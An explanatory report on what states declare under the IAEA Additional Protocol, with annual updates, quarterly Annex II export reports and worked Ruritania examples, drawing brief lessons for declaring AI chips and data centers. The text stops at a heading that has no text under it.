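# Annual Updates and Quarterly Export Reports under the IAEA Additional Protocol, and Their Lessons for Declaring AI Chips

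## What are these declarations, and why did states agree to make them?

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog of the United Nations system. In addition to its uranium and plutonium, a state with a protocol declares its nuclear research, the buildings on its nuclear sites, the factories that make certain equipment, and its exports of such equipment. It reports the exports separately every quarter, and most of the rest in an initial declaration followed by annual updates due by 15 May. About 146 states now have a protocol in force. An agreement on AI chips could use the same split, with yearly reports on what stays in place and more frequent reports on what moves.

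### Safeguards on nuclear material

The IAEA, based in Vienna, began work in 1957. It promotes civil uses of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the system of reports, inspections and analysis it uses to check that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

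Much of that work resembles an audit. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant keeps accounts of the material on hand, the state forwards them to the IAEA, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and sampling the material. Between visits, the agency uses cameras and seals to monitor it.

For most states, the legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and requires every other party to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that a state with such an agreement accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in its peaceful nuclear activities, at home or anywhere else under its control. Source material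 is natural or depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233.

"Comprehensive" refers to nuclear material, and the agreement covers little else. A state must describe the design of any plant that will hold nuclear material, but it does not have to declare a workshop that makes rotors for enrichment centrifuges if no uranium enters the building. It also does not have to declare a laboratory that studies enrichment without using uranium, or the purchase of pumps for a reactor it has not yet built. Uranium itself comes under full accounting only once it is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, so mines and ore mills are largely outside the agreement.

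### Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and through the 1980s inspectors checked its declared nuclear material without reporting a violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers under a Security Council resolution found a large secret weapons program that was developing more than one method of enriching uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad that the IAEA already inspected, in buildings its inspectors had no routine right to enter. The centrifuge effort relied on machine tools, special steel and parts that Iraqi buyers obtained from foreign companies, many of them German. Almost all of this activity could go on while the declared material remained accounted for, and no agreement required the supplying countries to tell the IAEA what their companies had sold.

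According to an IAEA account reproduced by Iran Watch, safeguards had concentrated on what states declared, but Iraq and then North Korea showed that safeguards also had to cover what states had not declared. A safeguards tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, adds South Africa, which revealed in the 1990s that it had built and then dismantled a secret weapons program. North Korea, by contrast, failed to give timely and accurate declarations and then refused to cooperate.

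The IAEA could take some new measures under its existing agreements, but others required authority that only states could grant, through a further agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text for that agreement in May 1997, after several years of preparation and negotiation. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) covers this process from 1991.

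### What the protocol adds

The protocol's main purpose is to help the IAEA detect undeclared nuclear material and activities. A hidden enrichment plant needs equipment that somebody has to make or import. If the IAEA knows who makes this equipment, who sells it and where it is supposed to go, it has a chance of noticing a program whose uranium never appears in any account.

Two annexes to the protocol list activities and goods that states must declare. Annex I lists 15 activities, mostly manufacturing, such as assembling gas centrifuges or building hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. The state declares where each activity takes place and on what scale. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials, from complete reactors to zirconium tubes, heavy water and pure graphite, and the state reports its exports of these.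 Some goods fall under both annexes. For zirconium tubes, the state declares the factory that makes them in its annual update and any exports in its quarterly report.

Declarations are more useful because the IAEA can check them in person. Under the protocol, it has a right called complementary access, which lets it visit declared locations and certain others outside ordinary inspections. The strength of this right depends on the location. On a nuclear site, inspectors may ask to see any building without a particular suspicion. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there on an inspection. To visit an Annex I factory off such a site, the IAEA must have a question to resolve about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it, and it normally gives the state a chance to explain first. A state that cannot open the factory must make every reasonable effort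 to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

NTI (2021) notes that the IAEA's powers cover import locations as well as manufacturing ones, so in principle inspectors can follow a listed item from the factory that made it to the address the importing state has confirmed. At these places they look around, measure radiation, wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, and read production and shipping records. They also have the right to take environmental samples at places the state never declared, although a state that cannot admit them may offer a neighboring location.

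The model text forbids the IAEA to verify the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors check a selection or follow up on inconsistencies, and much of what a state declares about its industry never leads to a visit. This limit was a concession to governments worried about commercial secrets and the cost of hosting inspectors. The text also lets governments restrict what inspectors see in order to protect proprietary information.

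The remaining, more mundane provisions require a state to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year and to let them use established communications systems, including satellite links. Visas and communications were real obstacles in 1991. Inspectors who have to apply for a visa before each visit cannot arrive at short notice.

### One model, many protocols

The Additional Protocol is a template, INFCIRC/540, rather than a single treaty that states join. The Board approved the template in 1997. Each state negotiates its own protocol based on it, the Board approves that protocol, and the state signs it. The protocol enters into force either on signature or after the state ratifies it. The European Union's non-nuclear-weapon states share one protocol with Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. Slovenia signed its own protocol in November 1998 and ratified it in July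 2000, according to the Republic of Slovenia's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Dodatnega protokola* (2000). It then joined the Euratom protocol in 2006.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement does not oblige a state to accept an additional protocol, but a state that accepts one must accept all of its measures. The foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* makes the text the standard for these states, whose protocols "shall contain all of the measures" in it. Once in force, a protocol binds the state like any other treaty. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the EU calls the two agreements together "the current verification standard under the NPT", but this is a political position that states without a protocol have no legal duty to share.

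The nuclear-weapon states have more freedom over what they accept. The Board asked the IAEA to negotiate with each of them on the measures that the state identified as useful for non-proliferation. All five have protocols, as does India, and NTI says the six vary significantly from the model. The United States accepted the whole text but kept a right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. The other four states' protocols mostly cover dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, and India's covers little beyond exports. This focus makes some sense, because searching for undeclared weapons work in a country that openly has nuclear weapons would prove nothing, but that country may still sell a reactor component to one that has promised not to build nuclear weapons.

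### Who has a protocol in force

The IAEA's most recent overall total is 144 states at 30 June 2025, made up of 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The IAEA's safeguards statement for 2025, published in 2026, again puts the first group at 138, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet El Balad. In June 2026 the EEAS statement welcomed Guinea and Somalia as newcomers that year. Adding them gives 146, but the IAEA has not announced that total.

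A state may sign an Additional Protocol years before bringing it into force. The status list in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Australia took less than three months in 1997, while the United States signed in June 1998 and brought its protocol into force in January 2009. At the end of 2024, Algeria, Belarus and Malaysia had signed protocols but not brought them into force, although Belarus and Malaysia had signed in 2005.

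A protocol makes it possible for the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, not just the material it declared, though reaching that conclusion may take years. El Balad reports that the IAEA reached it for 75 of the 138 states for 2025. For the other 63, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed, so its conclusion covered only declared material. Its conclusion was also limited to declared material for 32 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol.

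Several important states are missing from the IAEA list, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal from it. Argentina and Brazil are NPT members with their own enrichment plants. In September 2026, the EEAS was still urging Syria to conclude a protocol.

Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force, and applied it provisionally only from January 2016 until February 2021. The verification problems in Iran now extend well beyond the protocol. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable for almost a year to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, and that it had inspected only one declared facility, the Bushehr power reactor, since suspending field work in February.

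Saudi Arabia is the newest test of whether suppliers will insist on an additional protocol. In 2024 it took a step by giving up its small quantities protocol, the IAEA noted, which had suspended most of the detailed safeguards procedures that apply to states with more nuclear material. In July 2026 the United States announced a deal to equip the kingdom with a civil nuclear program. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that the deal allows inspections on as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, nonetheless called it "a very satisfactory outcome", according to Al-Monitor's *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'* (2026). Two hours is also the shortest notice the model protocol normally allows on a nuclear site. But limiting inspections to declared sites leaves open the gap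 that the protocol exists to close, and a lack of speed was not the inspectors' problem in Iraq.

### Why the nuclear case bears on AI chips

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Examples include the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for this work. A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers, along with their power and cooling equipment.

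AI chips are more usefully compared with nuclear equipment than with uranium. Like a reactor vessel, an advanced AI chip comes from one of a small number of manufacturers, needs an export license for some destinations, crosses a border, and then usually operates at a fixed address for years. A government or agency that wanted to keep track of these chips could ask about them when they ship and again once they are installed. If it inspected only the data centers that states had chosen to declare, it would have accurate accounts of those sites but no information about what foreign suppliers had delivered elsewhere, which was roughly the IAEA's position in Iraq in 1990.

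The IAEA's list also includes Taiwan, where the agency applies the model protocol's measures even though its relations with the authorities there are non-governmental. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agreement on these chips would need an arrangement for a place that many of its members do not recognize as a state.

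## What must a state report, and when?

Article 2 of the Additional Protocol lists the information a state must give the IAEA, and Article 3 sets the deadlines. Most of the information is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with updates by 15 May each year. A state must report exports of Annex II goods within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Some other items have their own deadlines, and a few have none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, this information supplements what a state already reports under its comprehensive safeguards agreement.

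The table follows the order of Article 2 in the model text, INFCIRC/540. "Initial and annual" means the state reports within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and then by 15 May each year. The last column gives the paragraph of Article 3 that sets the deadline.

| Article 2 | What the state reports | Deadline | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.(i) | Nuclear fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, where the state is involved | Initial and annual | a, b |
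| a.(ii) | Operational information that the IAEA identifies and the state agrees to give | By agreement | f |
| a.(iii) | Every building on each nuclear site, with a map | Initial and annual | a, b |
| a.(iv) | Scale of operations at each location with an Annex I activity | Initial and annual | a, b |
| a.(v) | Uranium mines, and uranium and thorium concentration plants | Initial and annual; output of a single mine or plant on request | a, b |
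| a.(vi)(a) | Holdings of source material not yet pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment | Initial and annual | a, b |
| a.(vi)(b), (c) | Exports and imports of that material for non-nuclear purposes | 15 May, for the previous calendar year | c |
| a.(vii) | Nuclear material exempt from safeguards | Initial and annual | a, b |
| a.(viii) | Certain waste no longer under safeguards | 180 days before further processing; changes of location by 15 May | e |
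| a.(ix)(a) | Exports of Annex II equipment and non-nuclear material | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter | d |
| a.(ix)(b) | Confirmation of an Annex II import | Within 60 days of the IAEA's request | g |
| a.(x) | Approved fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years | Initial and annual | a, b |
| b.(i) | Private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste, without nuclear material | Initial and annual | a, b |
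| b.(ii) | Activities near a site that the IAEA thinks may be connected with it | On request, "in a timely fashion" | none |
| c | Clarification of earlier declarations | On request | none |

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains each item and includes sample declarations from an invented country, Ruritania. The guidelines are advice, and only the protocol binds a state. But with minor exceptions, every state that had submitted declarations by 2004 had followed the earlier edition.

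### Research and long-term plans

Article 2.a.(i) requires a state to declare fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorizes or controls, or that is carried out on its behalf, even if no nuclear material is present. This applies to research anywhere, including projects the state pays for abroad. The rule covers seven areas: conversion of nuclear material, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (assemblies for studying chain reactions), reprocessing of used fuel, and processing of waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233.

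Basic science is exempt. In borderline cases, the IAEA suggests asking whether a successful result would have a direct application, and whether that application relates to one of the seven areas. A state would declare measurements of chemical reaction rates for a new reprocessing method because both answers are yes, but it would not declare similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope.

Safety research is harder to classify. The model text excludes work on health and environmental effects and on improved maintenance, but not work on safety. A state therefore declares a study of how to cool a reactor after a loss of coolant, but not work on a device that checks the cooling pipes for wear. The IAEA accepts that some projects will require judgment and encourages states to ask.

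A government may not know what private laboratories are doing, and Article 2.b.(i) requires less reporting on their research. The state must make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of the waste described above, but it has no duty to report private research on reactors or fuel. For any project the state reports, a general description is enough, with the project's location, purpose and progress. One Ruritanian entry describes a three-year university project to simulate how fuel burns in a reactor core. When a project stops, the state reports it one last time.

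Under Article 2.a.(x), a state declares its ten-year plans for construction and research once the responsible authorities have approved them. Ruritania's initial declaration includes a planned power station with three reactors in the west of the country. Its first update reduces the number of reactors to two and names the site. Once another reporting rule applies to a plan, such as the rule on early design information for a new plant, the state removes the plan from this declaration.

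### Sites and factories

A site declaration covers every building on a nuclear site, including those with no nuclear function. The state gives each building's size, use and, if not obvious from the use, main contents, and attaches a map. The sample declaration for Ruritania's research center has 26 entries, including a cafeteria, a visitor center and four security gates. This detail addresses the problem inspectors met at Tuwaitha, where secret work could use the staff, equipment and services of a declared research center.

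The state draws the boundary of the site itself, based on the design information it has given the IAEA. It must include installations on the same grounds that provide essential services, such as hot cells and waste treatment. A closed plant still counts until the state declares it decommissioned and the IAEA agrees. A hospital that uses depleted uranium as radiation shielding may declare only a room or two as its site.

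If a boundary looks odd, for example because it seems to bend around one building, the IAEA recommends that the state explain why. In the sample, Ruritania leaves out three buildings that were within the research center's earlier boundary. It explains in a note that researchers once studied low-grade uranium ore there, that the work stopped because the uranium would have cost too much, and that private companies now own the buildings.

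Article 2.b.(ii) lets the IAEA ask about places outside a site's boundary. Ruritania answers one such request by describing a machine-tool factory 2.4 km south of the research center. A state must make every reasonable effort to reply, but the protocol sets no deadline in days. In each request, the IAEA indicates how urgent the matter is and proposes a time for consultations.

Annex I covers factories, wherever they are. It lists 15 activities, the first seven of which concern equipment for enriching uranium by different methods, including centrifuges, diffusion and lasers. The other eight are building hot cells and manufacturing zirconium tubes, heavy water or deuterium, nuclear-grade graphite, flasks for irradiated fuel, reactor control rods, tanks designed to prevent a chain reaction, and machines for chopping up irradiated fuel.

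For each location, the state describes the product and the approximate scale of production. It can give the factory's capacity and how much of it was used, or just the output for the period. For example, a Ruritanian workshop that could assemble about 200 centrifuges a year made 20. A graphite plant with a capacity of about 1,000 metric tons a year ran at 60 percent, and nearly all of its graphite went to non-nuclear customers. The state also declares goods made for export. It does not declare a company that could make centrifuge rotors but makes none.

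### Uranium, thorium and waste outside the full accounts

The protocol requires simpler figures for uranium that is not yet pure enough for full accounting. The state declares the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of each uranium mine and of each plant that concentrates uranium or thorium ore. This includes plants that recover uranium as a by-product, such as a fertilizer factory that extracts it from phosphate. The state must report actual output only as a national total, although the IAEA may ask for the output of a particular mine or plant. Article 3 sets no deadline for the answer, but the IAEA suggests 60 days.

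The state also declares stocks of source material that has left the mine or mill but has not reached the required purity. It lists each location with more than 10 metric tons of uranium or 20 metric tons of thorium. It adds up its other stocks of more than one metric ton each and reports the sum if that exceeds the same limits. Some of this material has non-nuclear uses, such as the 58 metric tons of uranium that Ruritania lists at a paint company.

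Other material is exempt from safeguards at the state's request, either because the quantity is small or because the use is non-nuclear. The small-quantity exemption allows up to 10 metric tons of natural uranium, for example, or one kilogram of special fissionable material. Plutonium counts toward the kilogram at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium of lower enrichment at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. At 4 percent enrichment, the multiplier is 5 × 0.04², or 0.008, so a state with no other exempt fissionable material could exempt up to 125 kg of this uranium.

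Under the protocol, the state declares the quantities, uses and locations of nuclear material that is exempt from safeguards because the quantity is small. It also declares larger amounts that are exempt because they are for non-nuclear uses, until the material reaches its final form. For example, the state declares depleted uranium that a foundry is about to cast into radiation shields, but not the finished shields.

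The last item in this group is waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 but is no longer under safeguards. Much of it is high-level waste that plant operators have turned into glass, which contains very low concentrations of these materials. Each May, the state reports any such waste it moved during the previous year. If it plans to process the waste in a way that separates elements, it must tell the IAEA at least 180 days before the work starts. Repackaging the waste for storage does not require notice.

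Notice of plans to process waste has the only deadline in Article 3 that a state must count back from a future event. In the sample notice, the fictional state of Ruritania plans to start recovering plutonium from a tank of liquid waste on 30 November 2002, so its notice is due 180 days earlier, by 3 June. The notice is dated 2 May, 212 days ahead. If a state reported only afterward, the IAEA would learn of the plutonium when it was already separate from the waste.

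### Exports and imports

For each export of equipment or non-nuclear material on Annex II, the state reports what it sent, how much, when, and where the recipient intends to use it. The importing state doesn't have to report the shipment unless the IAEA asks it to confirm these details, in which case it has 60 days to reply.

The rule on confirmations originally referred, by mistake, to information provided "in accordance with paragraph (a) above", which concerns the confirming state's own exports. In corrigenda to its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), the IAEA changed this to information from another state about exports to the confirming state. The 2004 guidelines still use the old phrase, so the corrected model text is better to quote.

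States report some exports annually, by 15 May, rather than quarterly. These are exports of source material that is not pure enough to require full accounting, when the purpose is specifically non-nuclear and the quantity exceeds 10 metric tons of uranium or 20 of thorium. An example is uranium ore concentrate sold for paint or ceramics. The comprehensive safeguards agreement covers exports of such material for other purposes. The protocol therefore requires quarterly reports for exports of Annex II goods and annual reports for nearly everything else, including these uranium exports and new buildings on a site.

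The limits for source material apply to yearly totals. Ruritania sends Smalitania, another invented country, three shipments of 4.2, 3.2 and 4.9 metric tons of uranium within two months. None reaches 10 tons, but together they come to 12.3, so Ruritania reports all three. A state adds up small exports separately for each destination, but it adds up small imports from all suppliers together. If two states each sent 9 tons to the same country, neither would have to report its shipment, but the importer would have to report both.

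States report imports of source material for non-nuclear purposes in their routine annual declarations, but not imports of Annex II goods. If both countries have a protocol, the IAEA can often compare two independent reports of a large uranium sale without requesting either. For a reactor component, it has only the exporter's report until it asks the importing country for one.

The EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999) makes a further exception. Member states report exports of Annex II goods only when the goods leave the territory of Euratom, so zirconium tubes sent from Sweden to Spain do not appear in a quarterly report. The same limit applies to trade in source material, which Euratom reports on the states' behalf. Both the states and Euratom must submit declarations on sites and waste. The deadlines are the same as in the model text.

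### The first declarations

The quarterly duty starts when the protocol enters into force, so a state may owe an export report before its initial declaration is due. For example, Ruritania's protocol enters into force on 30 April 2001. Its first export report covers only the two months to 30 June and is due on 29 August. Its initial declaration is due on 27 October, 180 days after entry into force.

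The initial declaration covers eight items of Article 2. The IAEA asks for one document for each site and one for each of the seven other items, so a state with five sites would normally send 12. The documents describe the situation on a date that the state chooses within the 180 days allowed for the declaration.

The choice of reference date can affect when the first update is due. If 31 December falls within the 180 days, the IAEA suggests choosing it, because the information then matches a calendar year. A state whose protocol entered into force on 1 September 2025 would have to send its initial declaration by 28 February 2026. If it chose 31 December 2025 as its reference date, its first update of those eight items would be due on 15 May 2027 instead of 15 May 2026. Its report on source-material trade and movements of waste would still be due in May 2026.

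### Updates and requests

Each annual update covers the previous calendar year. A state with no changes still submits the declaration, with "No Change" in its header. A state with no Annex II exports in a quarter sends a report with the words "Nothing to Declare", so that the IAEA can distinguish it from a state that forgot to report.

If only some entries have changed, the state resubmits those entries in full. The IAEA assumes that any entry the state does not resubmit is still valid, so an outdated entry can remain in the record for years if nobody in the government notices the change.

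A state can send its update before the May deadline. The IAEA prefers to receive information as it becomes available, partly to avoid "a sudden flood of data on 15 May". A state can also correct an earlier declaration at any time. These documents form the basis of verification, and the IAEA (2016) warns that their quality and timeliness significantly affect how efficiently it can apply safeguards.

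The state and the IAEA agree case by case on when the state must provide operational information under Article 2.a.(ii). This information can include maintenance schedules, crane movements and transfers of empty casks for used fuel. An inspectorate that receives it in advance can use it to plan unannounced or short-notice inspections. The provision has no effect until the IAEA identifies the information it wants and the state agrees to provide it.

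Clarifications under Article 2.c also have no fixed deadline. The IAEA routinely requests them when an entry is unclear, and indicates in each request how soon it needs an answer. A good answer may make an inspection unnecessary.

### How old the information can be

An annual update may describe events from more than a year earlier. If a state converts a storeroom on a nuclear site into a laboratory on 1 January 2025, the change belongs in the update for 2025, which is due 499 days later, on 15 May 2026. If the conversion takes place on 31 December 2025, the same update is due 135 days later. For changes spread evenly through the year, the average delay is 317 days.

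Export reports are due on 30 May, 29 August, 29 November and 1 March (29 February in leap years). The 30 May report covers exports from January to March, so a state has 60 days to report an export made on 31 March and, outside leap years, 149 days to report one made on 1 January. In the other quarters, the longest delay is 150 or 151 days. The average delay is about 105 days, a third of the average for annual updates.

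Import confirmation can add to this. If the exporting state reports a shipment of 1 January on the last permitted day, and the IAEA asks the importing state about it that same day, the importing state has until 29 July to answer, 209 days after the goods left. In practice, the IAEA would also need time to read the report and decide whether to ask.

Even with a shorter delay, the annual figure for source material holdings would show only the stock on 31 December. A company could hold 300 metric tons of uranium concentrate in July and 20 in December, and the state would declare 20. Deliveries from abroad for non-nuclear use would appear in the import entries, but material from a domestic mine would not. The IAEA could try to infer a temporary rise in stocks from the country's total mine production, or ask the state to explain its figures.

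## What does a quarterly export report contain?

A quarterly export report is a table of shipments. Each entry covers one kind of item sent to one destination. Only goods listed in Annex II belong in the table, so how much the IAEA learns about a country's nuclear trade depends on what the annex lists and on whether exporters recognize that their products are on it.

### The seven groups of goods

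The goods fall into seven groups (Goodman and Stern, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, 2023). Most of the examples below come from Euratom's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), which uses the same list.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactors and their equipment | A pressure vessel that holds the reactor core |
| 2. Non-nuclear materials for reactors | Nuclear-grade graphite |
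| 3. Reprocessing plants and equipment | A machine that chops up irradiated fuel |
| 4. Fuel fabrication plants and equipment | Equipment that seals uranium inside its metal cladding |
| 5. Enrichment plants and equipment | A rotor tube for a gas centrifuge |
| 6. Heavy-water plants and equipment | A steel tower in which water and hydrogen sulfide exchange deuterium |
| 7. Uranium conversion plants and equipment | A system that turns uranium tetrafluoride into uranium hexafluoride |

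Many entries include technical limits. The list excludes complete reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. The heavy-water tower counts if it is 6 to 9 meters in diameter and can operate at 20 times atmospheric pressure. Graphite counts if its density is above 1.5 grams per cubic centimeter and its neutron-absorbing impurities are equivalent to less than five parts per million of boron.

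Some goods also have a minimum quantity for reporting. Under the model text, a state reports graphite for reactor use once its exports to one country exceed 30 metric tons in 12 months. In the IAEA's sample report, Ruritania declares a shipment of 34 tons.

Annex II does not list uranium or plutonium, because states already report movements of both under safeguards agreements. It also omits technical information, so a company that exports centrifuge drawings but no parts has nothing to enter in the quarterly report, even though the suppliers' own export controls now cover technology and software.

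### "Especially designed or prepared"

Most entries apply only to goods "especially designed or prepared" for a nuclear purpose. The phrase comes from the NPT, which bars its parties from supplying such equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the nuclear material involved will be under safeguards.

The test depends on the function the maker intended for the item. A pump designed to move coolant through a reactor core meets it, but a standard water pump does not, even if a nuclear power station buys one. The word "prepared" also covers equipment that the maker adapted from an ordinary design for nuclear use.

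Annex II has no general definition of the phrase, but its notes on particular plants show how the test works. Uranium conversion plants use furnaces, rotary kilns and distillation columns, all common in the chemical industry, but makers build most of these items to the customer's specifications, and some need special construction to withstand corrosive chemicals. According to the notes, ordinary parts can also add up to a specially designed system, such as the distillation equipment that brings heavy water to reactor grade. An exporter who looked at each part separately could miss such a system.

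Dual-use goods have both nuclear and non-nuclear applications, and generally fail the test. For example, a flow-forming machine, which stretches metal into thin-walled tubes, can make centrifuge rotors as well as parts for other industries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, keeps a separate list of dual-use goods that need a license, but none of these goods are in Annex II. The protocol therefore requires a government to report exports of rotor tubes to the IAEA, but not exports of the machines that make them.

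Covering only Annex II goods is a serious limit, because the reports would have missed the machine tools that Iraq bought for its centrifuge program. The protocol partly makes up for this by requiring a state that uses such a machine to make rotor tubes to declare the factory under Annex I. But a state with a secret program would be unlikely to declare it.

The negotiators discussed dual-use goods. An early draft of Annex I included factories that make beryllium or boron-10 and plants that recover tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. States could not agree on these, and the committee that negotiated the protocol dropped them. But according to Mayhew's *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, the committee also rejected proposals to put the words "especially designed or prepared" in the title of Annex II, so nothing in the protocol would stop the Board from adding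 dual-use goods later.

### Filling in an entry

The protocol requires four facts about each export: the identity of the item, the quantity, the location of intended use in the receiving state, and the date. The IAEA provides a form with a column for each of these. It also has columns for the Annex II paragraph number, cross-references and comments. An invented entry, for four reactor pumps that Ruritania sells to its neighbor Smalitania, would look like this, with the columns turned into rows:

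| Part of the form | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| State | Ruritania |
| Safeguards agreement | INFCIRC/000 |
| Protocol article | 2.a.(ix)(a) |
| Declaration number | 61 |
| Declaration date | 2026-08-18 |
| Declaration period | 2026-04-01 through 2026-06-30 |
| Entry | 1 |
| Ref. | (blank) |
| Annex II paragraph | 1.7 |
| Identity of specific items | Primary coolant pumps for a pressurized-water reactor; 22,000 m³ per hour each; stainless steel; serial nos. HP-417 to HP-420; made by Harbor Pump Works, 8 Quay Road, Pointsmore, Ruritania |
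| Quantity | 4 items |
| Location of intended use | Eastlake Power Station, 1 Lake Road, Eastlake, Smalitania |
| Export date | 2026-05-12 |
| Comments | (blank) |

The identity column takes the most work to fill in. The IAEA asks for whatever will help it recognize the item, including dimensions, capacity, materials, serial numbers and the manufacturer's address. An inspector at Eastlake could use the serial numbers to check that the pumps there are the ones Ruritania reported. For graphite or heavy water, the state gives specifications and a weight instead.

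The location is where the goods will be used, which may differ from the buyer's office. If a trading company in Smalitania's capital ordered the pumps, the entry would still name the power station. The export date must be a single day, but the state may give the day it believes the export took place. If it cannot give one, it explains why in the comments.

The form has no column for the price, export license, carrier or route, and no separate column for the seller, who may not be the manufacturer. The exporter also doesn't track the goods after they leave. If Eastlake sold two of the pumps to another power station in Smalitania, neither country would have to file a quarterly report on the sale. If Eastlake sold them abroad, Smalitania would be the exporter, and it would have to report the sale only if it had a protocol of its own.

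When the IAEA asks the importing state for confirmation, it sends the details from the exporter's entry. The importing state replies on the same form, citing the original entry (here Ruritania 61-1) and giving the date the goods arrived or writing "not received". The IAEA wants the answer to be specific enough to support a request for complementary access, so saying only that the pumps are somewhere in the country would not be enough.

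### From the exporter to the IAEA

A government usually has to collect the information from companies. In the United States, exporters report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS manages the national database and collects forms from companies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates.

According to the *Report Handbook for Locations*, a US government guide, a company must fill in Form AP-13 for each export, with almost the same information as the IAEA's form. It must also submit Form AP-2, which gives the company's location and contacts, and Form AP-1, on which a company official certifies that the information is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. The forms must reach BIS within 15 days of the end of the quarter. A company on a nuclear site that the IAEA has selected for safeguards uses different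 forms but has the same deadline, according to the *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2011).

BIS uses the forms to compile the US declaration. If an American company had shipped the four pumps on 12 May 2026, its forms would have been due on 15 July and the government's report to the IAEA on 29 August. The government has at least 45 days to check the forms and prepare the report. A company that later finds an error has 30 days to correct it.

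Import confirmations leave the government less time. When the IAEA asks about a shipment to the United States, BIS or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes the question to the importer, which names the building, and if necessary the room, that holds the goods. The 2011 handbook gives the company 30 working days to reply, which is about 42 of the 60 days the United States has to answer the IAEA.

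The reporting work appears modest. The handbook for locations estimated that about 129 companies and other organizations would spend 3,357 hours a year on all their reports under the protocol, or 26 hours each. The 2011 handbook put the total at 844 hours for the same number of respondents. These are advance estimates by the agencies that wrote the rules, and they leave out the government's own work.

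A national authority also has to find the exporters. It will know the operator of a research reactor, but may never have heard of a small company that makes reactor components. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, describe how the US Department of Energy trains other countries to look for such companies on websites and in trade publications. Officials then answer a series of yes-or-no questions on a computer to decide whether an activity must be declared. If they decide it doesn't have to be, they are advised to record why, in case the IAEA asks later.

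States can prepare their declarations with Protocol Reporter 3.0, free software that the IAEA developed with the Department of Energy and released in 2016. Companies and site managers can draft their own entries in it, and the national authority then reviews them and assembles the submission, so only the authority needs to know the protocol in detail. States can submit declarations through the IAEA's secure website, the State Declarations Portal.

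### Transfers inside the European Union

EU countries report their own exports of Annex II goods but may delegate this to the European Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025) lists 26 countries under the shared Euratom protocol. France, as a nuclear-weapon state, has a separate protocol.

Sweden must report zirconium tubes that it sends to Spain, and Spain must confirm their arrival if the IAEA asks. Article 2 of the shared protocol doesn't cover these tubes, because they never leave Euratom's territory. But Annex III, which the model text lacks, requires each state to give the IAEA the corresponding information on transfers to other member states. It also requires Euratom to report when the less pure uranium and thorium that it declares on member states' behalf moves from one member state to another.

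The shared protocol therefore generally covers trade inside the EU. Annex III sets no deadline of its own, but it requires the same information as the export reports, so it is most naturally read as requiring quarterly reports too. Deliveries to France count as transfers to another member state, while deliveries from France fall under the French protocol. The United Kingdom left Euratom in 2020, so sales to British customers are now ordinary exports.

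In every state with a protocol, quarterly reports exclude domestic sales. If a German manufacturer supplies a German fuel plant, for example, the sale does not appear in any quarterly report.

### How Annex II aged

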